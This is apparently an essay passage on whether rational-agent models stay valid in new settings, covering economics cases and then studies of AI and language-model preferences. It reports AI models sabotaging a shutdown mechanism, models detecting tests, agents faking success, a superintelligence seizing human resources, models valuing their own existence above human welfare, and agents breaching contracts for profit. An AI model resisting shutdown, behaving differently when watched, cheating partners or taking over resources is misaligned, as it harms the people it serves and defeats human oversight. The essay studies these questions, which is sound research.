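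Six cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially since several conditions usually differ at once between cases. Economists also picked some of these cases because they could calculate the best choice, so they may be simpler than most business decisions. Comparisons within a case are better evidence. List's experiment supports an effect of practice, the Indian trial an effect of advice, and the Texas auctions an effect of scale.

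None of these studies varied competition while holding everything else fixed, even though Friedman's argument depends most on competition. The nearest evidence is a 2007 survey by Bloom and John Van Reenen of 732 manufacturing firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak, as Friedman would expect. They were also more common among family firms that had passed control to the eldest son, and some badly managed firms survived even in competitive industries.

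## Does a model that worked in one setting carry over to a new one?

The rational-agent model fits penalty kicks and the bids of large Texas power companies fairly well. Anyone who wants to apply it to a new tax or a new kind of machine also needs to know whether it will still fit when conditions change.

### Looking under the hood

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, first published in 1992, Hausman (2012) traces Friedman's claim that realistic assumptions don't matter to a tempting but faulty argument. The argument is that because a good theory correctly predicts the things it is meant to explain, the only way to judge a theory is to check those predictions.

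Hausman compares this with buying a used car. A good used car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, but a buyer has reason to look at the engine as well as take a road test, because the test covers only a small sample of the driving she will do. If she could test the car's whole future, she wouldn't need a mechanic. Similarly, people need theories mostly for situations where they don't yet know what will happen.

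Suppose the chair sellers in a town have always charged the profit-maximizing price. If they calculate marginal cost, their prices will probably still maximize profit after the government introduces a new tax. If they copied a successful rival years ago, their prices may no longer do so. Past prices are the same in both cases, so an economist who wants to predict prices after the tax has to find out how the sellers set them.

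Hausman grants that some faults in a theory are harmless, as a broken air conditioner is in Alaska. He also grants that inspecting a theory matters less when it has a long track record, but he thinks inspection is still worthwhile when the theory breaks down or someone puts it to a new use. He considers Friedman's concession about surveys sensible but inconsistent with Friedman's own position.

Herbert Simon wrote in 1963 that a theory's conclusions will be approximately correct if real conditions are close enough to its assumptions. Economists who inspect a model's assumptions therefore need to know how far each one can be from the truth before the error becomes too large for their purpose.

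### Inflation and unemployment

In an address published in 1968, Friedman himself examined the mechanism behind the link between unemployment and inflation. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips had shown that wages in Britain tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow then drew a similar curve for prices in the United States and described it as a menu of choices between unemployment and inflation. Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation.

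Friedman argued that this would work only for a while:

1. People expect stable prices. The government increases the money supply, and spending rises.
2. Firms raise their prices and offer somewhat higher wages. Workers still expect the old prices, so the jobs look better paid than they are, and more people take them. Because prices have risen faster than wages, labor has become cheaper for employers. Unemployment falls.
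3. Workers notice what their wages buy and demand more. Labor becomes as expensive as before, and unemployment returns to its old level, but inflation is now higher.

In the recession of 1973–75, inflation and unemployment rose together. Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* quotes two economists who call Friedman's prediction "one of the greatest successes of out-of-sample forecasting by a macroeconomist". Other economists have blamed much of that inflation on other causes, such as the jump in oil prices, so the episode is not a clean test of the prediction.

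Picchio also points out that Friedman's opponents could have quoted his 1953 essay against him, because the curve had correctly predicted what it was meant to predict, which did not include workers' beliefs about prices. Friedman found the curve's weakness by asking why the pattern existed.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this into a general objection to using fitted patterns to choose policies. In his version of the inflation example, sellers trade in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of her own good but not the general level of prices. If her price goes up, demand for her good may have risen, and then she should produce more. But perhaps all prices are rising, in which case she has no reason to. She makes the best guess she can from past experience, and total output follows the rule

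output above trend = θβ × (actual price level − expected price level), where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own good has become more valuable. The variance τ² measures how much prices in different markets move relative to one another, and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. With prices in logarithms, the difference in brackets is roughly unexpected inflation.

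Suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so θβ is ½. Inflation has averaged 2% for years, and everyone expects 2%.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of high demand | 4% | 2% | +1% |
| A year of low demand | 0% | 2% | −1% |
| A policy of 6%, as the old pattern predicts | 6% | 2% | +2% |
| A policy of 6%, once people expect it | 6% | 6% | 0 |

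An economist who plots the past years will find that output above trend reliably equals half of inflation, minus 1. But the "minus 1" is there only because people expected 2% inflation, and the new policy changes what they expect. The slope, θ, can change too. If the policy also makes prices erratic enough to triple σ², θ falls from ½ to ¼, and the same surprise has half the effect.

Lucas accepted that the large economic models of his day forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept adjusting the equations to fit their latest errors, which works as long as behavior drifts slowly. Lucas argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a different policy.

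The errors can be large. In another of Lucas's examples, a government gives firms a tax credit for buying equipment. Firms buy somewhat more if they think the credit is permanent, but they rush to buy if they think it will soon end. Lucas calculated that, with realistic interest and depreciation rates, a credit lasting one year on average, after an average wait of five years, would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent one. He expected a more realistic model of delays to reduce this figure somewhat.

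### Why Lucas wanted more rationality

Lucas concluded from examples like these that economists should model the rational agent more fully, rather than rely less on theory. The fitted line mixes people's expectations, which policy changes, with things that policy mostly leaves alone, such as how easily sellers can store goods and how willing they are to work more this year and less next. An economist who models these separately can work out what a rational seller would do under a policy that nobody has tried.

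Forecasting how people will respond to a new policy also requires an assumption about what they will expect. Lucas used John Muth's hypothesis of rational expectations, under which people's expectations match the true probabilities. He applied it only to policies that people know about and understand. He thought no model could forecast the response to a string of unannounced government decisions, because the economist can't tell what people believe is going on.

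Lucas's argument proves that fitted patterns can break when policy changes, but not that the deeper quantities in his own model are stable. If sellers follow rules of thumb, β may shift too. How much a pattern shifts after a particular change is also an empirical question, and sometimes it may shift very little. Lucas was right to examine what produces the patterns, or in Hausman's terms to look under the hood, but he assumed that an optimizing agent produces them.

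### A forecast that came true

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden tested a rational-choice model by using it to forecast how many people would ride the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) to work, while the system was still under construction around San Francisco. Planners at the time used "gravity models", which predict more trips between two districts if the districts are large and the journey between them is short. These models were of little use for predicting how travelers would respond to a new kind of train.

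McFadden started with individual travelers. Each picks the option with the highest utility, which depends on time, cost and other features that a researcher can measure, plus a personal element that she can't. Under a standard assumption about the personal element,

share choosing option i = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + …),

where Vᵢ is the measurable part of the utility of option i. Data on car and bus trips show how much weight people give to time and cost. A researcher can then use the same weights to calculate V for a train that nobody has ridden.

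His team surveyed travelers in 1972 and 1973, before they could use BART, and interviewed them again in 1975. ACCESS Magazine (2002) published his comparison.

| How people get to work | Forecast | Outcome | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. McFadden describes it as loosely based on a gravity model "with a dollop of BART boosterism". Such optimism was common. In a 1989 study of ten federally funded rail projects, Don Pickrell found that forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average (Transfers Magazine, 2019).

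McFadden's success is impressive because he made the forecast in advance and it concerned a new option. But that option was the only new part of the setting, since the same people were making the same trips to work. He also admits in ACCESS Magazine that he was partly "right for the wrong reasons". He had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running. A planner who used the model to decide whether stations needed parking lots could have made a serious mistake, because the model understated how much riders would depend on cars and buses to reach the train.

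The formula can also go wrong when a new option is added. Suppose V is 0 for driving and −1 for the bus, so 73% of people drive and 27% take the bus. If a train opens with a V of −1.5, the predicted shares are 63% for driving, 23% for the bus and 14% for the train. The formula predicts that the train will take 14% of drivers and 14% of bus riders, however much it resembles a bus. A real train would probably take a larger share of bus riders than of drivers. The BART forecast predicted too many bus riders and too few drivers, which is consistent with this flaw, though the errors may have other causes.

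### Forecasting mergers

Economists who advise competition authorities also have to predict the effects of a merger before it happens. In a merger simulation, they estimate demand from past sales and assume that each firm sets the price that maximizes its own profit, given its rivals' prices. From this they infer the firms' costs, and then they calculate the prices that would maximize the merged firm's profit.

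Suppose two airlines serve the same route, and each sells 160 − 2p + r seats a day, where p is its own fare and r is its rival's. Both charge $120 and sell 40 seats. Assuming each airline charges its most profitable fare, the economist infers that a seat costs them $100. If the airlines merge, passengers who switch between them stay with the same company, so the most profitable fare for both is $130. The simulation therefore predicts a fare increase of about 8%.

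In 2006 the economist Craig Peters compared simulations of this kind with actual fares after five American airline mergers in the 1980s. The simulations were generally inaccurate. After Continental and People Express combined, for example, fares rose much more than predicted. Peters attributed much of the error to the supply side, meaning that costs had changed or that the airlines were not competing as the model assumed. In the example, if the merger raised the cost of a seat to $120, the best fare would be $140, and the fare would rise by twice the forecast amount.

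The airlines may well have been maximizing profit before and after the mergers, but the forecasts could still fail because they also assumed that a merger changes only ownership.

### From the soccer field to the laboratory

Skill at one task may also fail to carry over to another with the same mathematical structure. In a 2008 laboratory study, however, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had professional soccer players from Spain play a simple game for money, with winning chances modeled on penalty kicks, and a card game in which the best strategy is to play one card 40% of the time and each of three others 20%. They reported that the professionals came very close to the theoretical strategy, while students did not.

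In a 2010 paper, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found otherwise when they tested American professional soccer players, world-class poker players, bridge professionals and students in games of the same kind. The four groups generally did not play close to the theory's predictions. Levitt and his co-authors thought the most likely explanation was that professionals could not transfer their skill from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one.

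John Wooders re-examined the 2008 data the same year and found that professionals who had played an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second. Their overall averages were therefore closer to the theory's predictions than their play in either half. By several measures, the students fit the theory more closely than the professionals did. The evidence that equilibrium play carries over to new games is therefore weak, although the professionals in these experiments had little time to get used to the games.

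### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers face a problem of this kind with no chance to correct a mistake. In another passage reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, they distinguish the time before AI can kill everyone from the time after. They argue that developers will have to rely in the second period on methods they could test only in the first.

They compare this with making a co-worker named Bob the dictator of a country. We could first make him the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power, but good behavior there would tell us little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up. Developers could try to trick an AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over, or try to read its intentions from its internal states. Either way, they would depend on a theory of how its mind works and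 changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not test that theory under the conditions that matter.

This argument strongly supports caution, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that developers should not push ahead, but it gives much weaker support to any particular forecast. If tests can't settle the matter, the forecast has to rest on theory, and the main formal theory they offer describes agents that maximize expected utility. Their critics reply that an untested idealization is least reliable in this situation. One commenter on the post wrote that a theory deserves trust for its predictive record, not because nobody has a better one. Another thought that research strong enough to support the book's confidence would look like 20 papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way and mapping the cases in which the problem can be avoided, which is close to what Simon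 asked of economists.

Researchers can still investigate why current systems behave as they do. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The AI researcher Neel Nanda investigated and concluded that the models were mostly confused about which instructions took priority. A Palisade employee replied that some models resisted even after explicit instructions about priorities. The cause matters for prediction because confusion should become rarer as models improve and instructions become clearer, but a model that resists because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task might resist more effectively as it becomes more capable.

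Another participant warned that advanced models often detect when they are being tested, so their behavior in a test may be a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere. If so, even a correct explanation of what a model did in the test may not apply outside it.

### An agent with one more option

In economists' principal-agent models, a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from hers and whom she can't fully watch. The economist Robin Hanson used these models to criticize a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually gain influence while pursuing goals that differ from ours. Hanson argued that the scenario required enormous "agency rents" (the extra pay an agent can extract because the principal can't monitor it) and that the models imply nothing so extreme.

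Suppose a company pays an agent $35 if a project succeeds. Hard work costs the agent the equivalent of $10 and gives an 80% chance of success, while doing nothing gives 50%.

| What the agent does | Expected pay | Cost to the agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard | $28.00 | $10 | $18.00 |
| Does nothing | $17.50 | $0 | $17.50 |
| Fakes a success | $35.00 | $5 | $30.00 |

If only the top two options exist, the agent works hard and earns a rent of $18. The rent is a loss to the company, but it may still be better off than if it had hired no one. If the agent can also fake a success for $5, it does so, and the company pays $35 and gets nothing, even though the agent is just as rational as before.

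Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they exclude the accidents that many writers on AI fear. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett discussed an AI that is rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide and whose owner doesn't realize it could do so through a chemical reaction that would kill everyone. He said that economists may have paid little attention to such cases because their conclusions follow so directly from their assumptions. The models also usually assume that the principal reasons at least as well as the agent and that courts can enforce the contract.

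Christiano gave a different reply. He expected ordinary rents, but thought AI systems could save them and later use their wealth against people in a conflict. A model of the job doesn't cover what the agent does with its earnings, so the economic literature provides no evidence for either side on this point.

### A superintelligence that holds back

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, assumes the kind of superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, one that wants resources and cares nothing for people, but reaches a more hopeful forecast. If people can punish theft without using too many resources, the AI trades with them. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes only part of what they produce so that they will stay. If they can do neither, it taxes them rather than taking everything, because people who lose everything will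 produce less in future.

This last case depends on how much the AI cares about the future. Let S be what it gains by taking everything now, s its income in each later period if it does so, and T its income per period from taxes. If δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, it prefers taxes when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100 and T is 40. The table shows how the choice depends on the other two numbers.

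| δ | Later income after taking everything (s) | Total from taxes | Total from taking everything | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 400 | 190 | Taxes |
| 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 110 | Takes everything |
| 0.9 | 60 | 400 | 640 | Takes everything |

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, which favors the top row. He also assumes that the AI's income falls below T once it has taken everything, and the bottom row removes that assumption. If the AI could use the same land and energy to run machines that earn more than people pay in taxes, s would be larger than T, and no amount of patience would stop it from taking everything.

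Thompson answers that even if the AI is better than people at everything, its computing power may be worth more on other problems, so it would gain by leaving routine work to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. It is a good reason to trade with people who already have the means to live, but it doesn't guarantee that their work is worth more than the land and energy they need to stay alive.

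His forecast also allows for bad outcomes. He notes that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since an AI could keep enslaved people healthy so that they produce more. If the AI doesn't want anything people own but harms them as a side effect, as a polluting factory might, he suggests that people could pay it to stop. That would work only if people had something the AI wanted and a way to make it keep the bargain.

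Forecasts of ruin and forecasts of restraint both assume a rational, self-interested agent. The forecasts differ on what people can offer it, how easily it could replace them, and who could punish it. Economists can estimate the cost of replacing human workers with today's machines, but to apply those estimates to a superintelligence, they would again have to assume that a pattern from one setting holds in another.

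## Do language models choose like expected-utility maximizers?

Researchers can test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, although they can't test a superintelligence. People increasingly use these models to shop, invest and negotiate on their behalf. Economists' methods suit the models well because a model can answer thousands of questions about budgets and gambles, each in a fresh session so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

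### A near-perfect score on an easy test

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time, divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. They then checked the purchases against GARP, the test of whether purchases could all come from maximizing one utility function. The task had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. With 100 repetitions of each version, the model made 10,000 decisions. Andrews gives its average CCEI as above 0.997 in every version, where 1 means full consistency with GARP. It scored higher than the people in a parallel experiment with 347 Americans.

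Two-good budgets are an easy test because very simple rules pass it. A program that always spent 50 points on each good would score exactly 1 without reading the prices, since those purchases maximize the product of the two amounts. With two goods, a shopper also passes the whole test if no two of her purchases conflict directly, because any longer cycle of revealed preferences includes such a conflict. With three or more goods, she could still fail. The score also depends on which budgets the researcher offers. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) describes an agent that can look more rational by this measure as its preferences become less stable.

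GPT-3.5 chose less consistently when Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. The original prompt stated prices as "one point buys so many units". Rewording this as "one unit costs so many points", without changing the budgets, significantly lowered the model's consistency. Consistency also fell when the model had to choose from 11 baskets instead of dividing the points freely.

Assigning the model a role had mixed effects. Its consistency hardly changed when Chen and colleagues asked it to act as a woman, a young child or a person with a college education. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. A role may reasonably change a model's preferences, but the choices it makes within that role should still be consistent with each other.

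### The four axioms, with and without reasoning

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning or thinking. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects compliance with the VNM axioms in small, publicly downloadable models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families.

| Axiom | What the researchers asked | What counted as a violation |
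|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same choice twice, with the options swapped | A different answer, or a refusal to compare |
| Transitivity | All three comparisons among three options | Answers that form a circle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0 to 100% | Switching between the two more than once |
| Independence | A choice between two gambles, before and after mixing both with a third | A reversed preference |

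Models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once. Without reasoning, models often failed basic requirements.

The continuity and independence tests, however, are weaker evidence than they seem. Their prompts told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so the results partly reflect how well it follows that instruction. One sample question offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option has the same odds and a larger prize, so the answer is obvious. In the Allais problems, neither gamble is better in every respect, so a model could pass the easier test and still choose as most people do there.

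Other tasks did not specify a goal, so they give better evidence. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B chose between sure amounts and gambles almost entirely by their average payoffs. It weighted probabilities nearly as stated and showed little loss aversion. In these choices, it fit expected utility theory better than people usually do.

Expected-utility theory fit less well when Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell small items, such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them. On average, it would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. This exposes it to a money pump, because at those prices a trader could repeatedly sell it an item for $7.89, buy the item back for $5.17, and keep the $2.72 difference. People typically ask more to sell an item than they would pay for it, which makes them miss some good trades. Tak and colleagues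 suggest that training a model to be helpful may teach it to name a fair price when it should be looking after its own interests.

The models' attitude to risk also depended on the prompt. When asked to express even mild fear, the models never gambled, so a utility function fitted to choices under one prompt may not predict choices under another.

Expected utility theory requires consistent beliefs as well as consistent preferences. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. By its own estimates, it should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10 together but return only $1 whether or not it rains. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Paleka and colleagues checked forecasts for such contradictions. They found substantial violations even in models that used extended reasoning.

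### Preferences read from a model's scores

Economists normally have to infer the strength of a preference from choices, but some language models allow a more direct measurement. A model produces text in small units called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a score. If uᵢ is the score of token i, the chance that the model produces it is

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / (e^(u₁/τ) + e^(u₂/τ) + …),

where τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls randomness. With τ = 1 this is the formula McFadden used to forecast train ridership, with scores in place of utilities.

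Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this match to study twelve models available in June 2026. Seven were open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, whose scores they could read. For the other five (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), they relied mainly on repeated answers. Each model chose between investments by giving a single letter, without reasoning first.

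They described each investment by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, both in percent, and fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to about 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one fund offers 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another offers 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With the lower β, the funds are worth 5.6 and 8.9, so the model picks the riskier one. With the higher β, they are worth 4.5 and 0.5, and it picks the safer one. A customer who doesn't mention risk could therefore end up with a different portfolio depending on which company's model she uses.

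Buchanan and Foster also scored the models' consistency from 0 to 1. All twelve always favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk. The table gives other results for five of them.

| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical options alike | Ignores an irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
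| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

For the second column of scores, options A and B were the same investment, so a consistent model would choose each letter half the time. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 chose the same letter almost every time. For the last column, the researchers added a third investment that was worse than the other two. If a model assigned each investment a stable utility, adding the third would not change the odds between the first two. A score of 0.122 means those odds changed by a factor of about 15.

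Buchanan and Foster point out that a bias toward one letter does no harm when the options are identical. It matters more when the options are close but not identical. The rankings were mostly stable, but how strongly a model preferred one option to another depended on details that should be irrelevant.

Raising an investment's value by one unit changed the token scores of Llama 3.1 (8B), an older and smaller model, by only 0.04, compared with about 1.5 for Gemma 4. A model that barely distinguishes between options will do well on the last two measures because nothing changes its odds much, so Llama's high scores don't make it the most rational of the five.

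Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) toward two levels of risk aversion, with β at 0.0001 and 0.0045. They measured β at 0.000087 and 0.00456 on choices the model had not seen in training. This supports the selection reading of the coherence argument, since training produced the behavior it rewarded. But the new choices were of the same kind as those in training, so the result doesn't show that the model would be equally risk-averse in other kinds of decisions, such as managing a hospital's budget.

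### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity where no calculation gives the answer. GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, all with reasoning switched off, read pairs of short stories and chose the worse moral violation. Each story in a pair violated a different principle, such as loyalty or fairness. The stories covered seven principles at six levels of severity, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

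In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fit a single ranking in the weak sense that the model chose the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. Only 8 sets passed at a threshold of 90%. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, passing the weaker test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6. Wasson and colleagues also checked whether a model might be drawing at random from several consistent rankings, but only 13 sets fit that pattern.

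Reversing the order of the stories changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. Grok ranked one principle as the most serious of the seven in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of that model's 12 sets. A made-up example with three violations shows how this can happen.

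| | Judges A worse than B | Judges B worse than C | Judges A worse than C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% | Circle |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | Circle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

The model's judgments are cyclic in both orders, but the cycles run in opposite directions, and averaging the judgments gives a transitive ranking. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity scores also use an average over two orders, so they may overstate how consistent a model is when it sees the options only once.

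### Do larger models have more coherent values?

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 23 language models, 18 of them open, in early 2025 or before. They used 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers and fitted a utility to each outcome.

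Because a model sometimes answers the same question differently, they treated each utility as varying at random around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μₓ and μᵧ and standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, then

chance of choosing x over y = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. The more closely this formula fits a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

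Models that did better on a standard test of knowledge had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among the largest models, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop real value systems as they grow, including some their developers would not want. In some cases, models valued their own existence above human well-being.

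One objection is that forced choices may create the coherence they seem to measure. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it is unable to compare two outcomes, so the test can't detect the incomplete preferences that Thornley thinks a capable agent might have. An answer can also hide reasoning that contradicts it. In a transcript from Tak and colleagues, a model could choose $20, $30 or "Indifferent". It reasoned that it had no preferences and couldn't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

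Forced answers alone can't explain the low rate of circles, though. If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, any three outcomes would form a circle a quarter of the time. The choices must follow some ordering of the outcomes, but that ordering need not come from values that guide the model's actions. A program that chose between options by counting their pleasant words would also produce few circles.

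Pooling is a more serious worry. Wasson and colleagues warn that any test can produce an artificial ranking if it averages over wordings or orders before checking for structure. Their result doesn't prove that this happened in the earlier study, which used different questions and models. To find out, researchers would have to count the circular preferences separately for each order.

Even a low rate of circles leaves many of them, because there are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500. A rate of 1% would mean roughly 207,000 circles, and a trader who could question the model cheaply would need to find only one to exploit it.

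### Auctions and shopping

Efficient market results are weak evidence about the traders, as the experiments with random traders showed, so tests of language models in markets have to separate the models' behavior from the effect of the rules. The auction experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) makes this possible because it recorded bids as well as outcomes, in 30 trials with each of two language models. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins a single item but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do, because with a lower bid you might miss the chance to buy it for less than that, and with a higher bid you might pay more.

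With both models, the bidder who valued the item most won it in every trial. But one model always bid its exact value, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close.

Both models reached full efficiency partly because the auction's rules can produce an efficient result even when bids are slightly off. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 4, and each bids 5% too little. The bids are 9.5, 7.6 and 3.8, so the bidder who values the item most still wins. The bids still have to be roughly accurate, as the models' were. If each bidder instead picked a random bid between zero and her value, the bidder who values the item most would win only about 57% of the time.

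Rules had a clearer effect on bargaining. In free conversation, negotiations ended in agreement in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other. Both rates rose to 100% when Albayaydh and Zhao made the models follow a fixed sequence of offers and replies.

Markets full of language models may also behave differently from markets full of people because the models resemble one another. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews several 2025 studies of this. In laboratory markets, language models varied less in their behavior than human traders did. In online shopping, AI agents concentrated their purchases on a few products, and a model update could shift market shares substantially. Becker's random shoppers produced orderly demand partly because their choices were independent. If a million shoppers use the same model, they will share its mistakes,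 which won't cancel out.

### Keeping and breaking contracts

Contracts require a longer series of connected decisions. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate a catering contract in ordinary English. The models then carried it out over several simulated weeks of payments and production, as prices changed, food spoiled and some deliveries went missing.

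When there was little uncertainty, the models agreed on contracts that both sides could keep and that benefited both. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached such contracts, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models also added clauses about what would happen if something went wrong only when the prompt told them to. An expected-utility maximizer should do well under this kind of uncertainty, because it chooses by weighing uncertain outcomes.

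After signing, the models often broke their contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to meet. In between 16% and 90% of episodes, they cheated partners who were keeping their side of the bargain. The basic game didn't enforce the contract, so an agent that cared only about its own profit would break it whenever doing so raised that profit. These breaches therefore fit the rational-agent model better than the poor negotiating does.

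Sajja and colleagues then tried direct instructions not to cheat and institutional incentives against it. The rate of cheating fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the models earned significantly less. A profit maximizer would respond to the incentives, because they make cheating less profitable, but not to an instruction that didn't affect its profits. We could say that the models' utility functions also reward obedience, but that explanation would have to predict what the models do in new cases too.

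### How far does the consistency extend?

More capable models do tend to be more consistent within one kind of question. The results from Mazeika and colleagues suggest this, as does a 2025 study by Cedro and colleagues, which Reusens and colleagues describe. Larger and newer models in that study had sharper and more stable preferences about everyday trade-offs, such as whether to accept a longer wait for a discount.

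The trend is not uniform. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku violated transitivity more often than the much older Llama 3.1 (8B). Reasoning may matter more than size, at least for gambles, where a model can calculate and compare the average payoffs. It is less clear that reasoning would help a model choose between loyalty and fairness, because there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and the two that included the newest models had them answer without reasoning.

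Consistency across prompts is much weaker. Reordering the options, adding one that nobody should want, assigning the model a role and mentioning fear each changed the results in at least one study. Reusens and colleagues also cite evidence that language models are more susceptible than people to nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options themselves. These findings count against the claim that one utility function describes a model's choices in every setting, though people are inconsistent in many of these ways too.

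Short questions also leave out most of what an agent does when it works for days. In these tests, a model usually chooses between options that someone else has listed, whereas an agent running a charity has to find its own options and keep track of its earlier trades. It could answer every short question about literacy and long life consistently and still make trades months apart that undo each other.

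On long tasks, it also matters what an agent's mistakes have in common. Suppose two purchasing agents each miss their daily spending target by $100. The first is equally likely to spend too much or too little, while the second always spends too much. If we repeat the task many times,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

Both agents have an average squared error of 10,000, but the first agent's comes entirely from variance and the second's entirely from its average error. After 100 days, the first will typically be about $1,000 over or under target, while the second will have overspent by $10,000. People who expect AI to pursue unwanted goals worry about the second pattern, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out and are unlikely to form a plan.

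The models that Sajja and colleagues tested made both kinds of mistake. Their breaches of contract consistently favored their own profit, but they also signed contracts that gave both sides less than they could have gained. A consistent error doesn't prove that an agent has a goal, because the overspending agent may want to please suppliers or may be misreading a column of prices. A researcher could test this by changing the layout of the price list. An agent that had misread the column would probably stop overspending, but one that wanted to please suppliers would find another way to do so.

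### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could begin by giving Allais's problems to the strongest current models, with reasoning switched on and no instruction to maximize anything. They should ask each question in several wordings and orders and count the violations in each version before averaging. If violations became rare in every version, that would support the claim that capable AI satisfies the VNM axioms, which most people violate on these problems.

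A second experiment could place a money pump inside a long task. Early in a month-long project, a supplier might offer to replace A with B, and weeks later another might offer to replace B with a slightly worse version of A. Researchers could test whether the agent detects the connection, and whether more capable agents do so more often.

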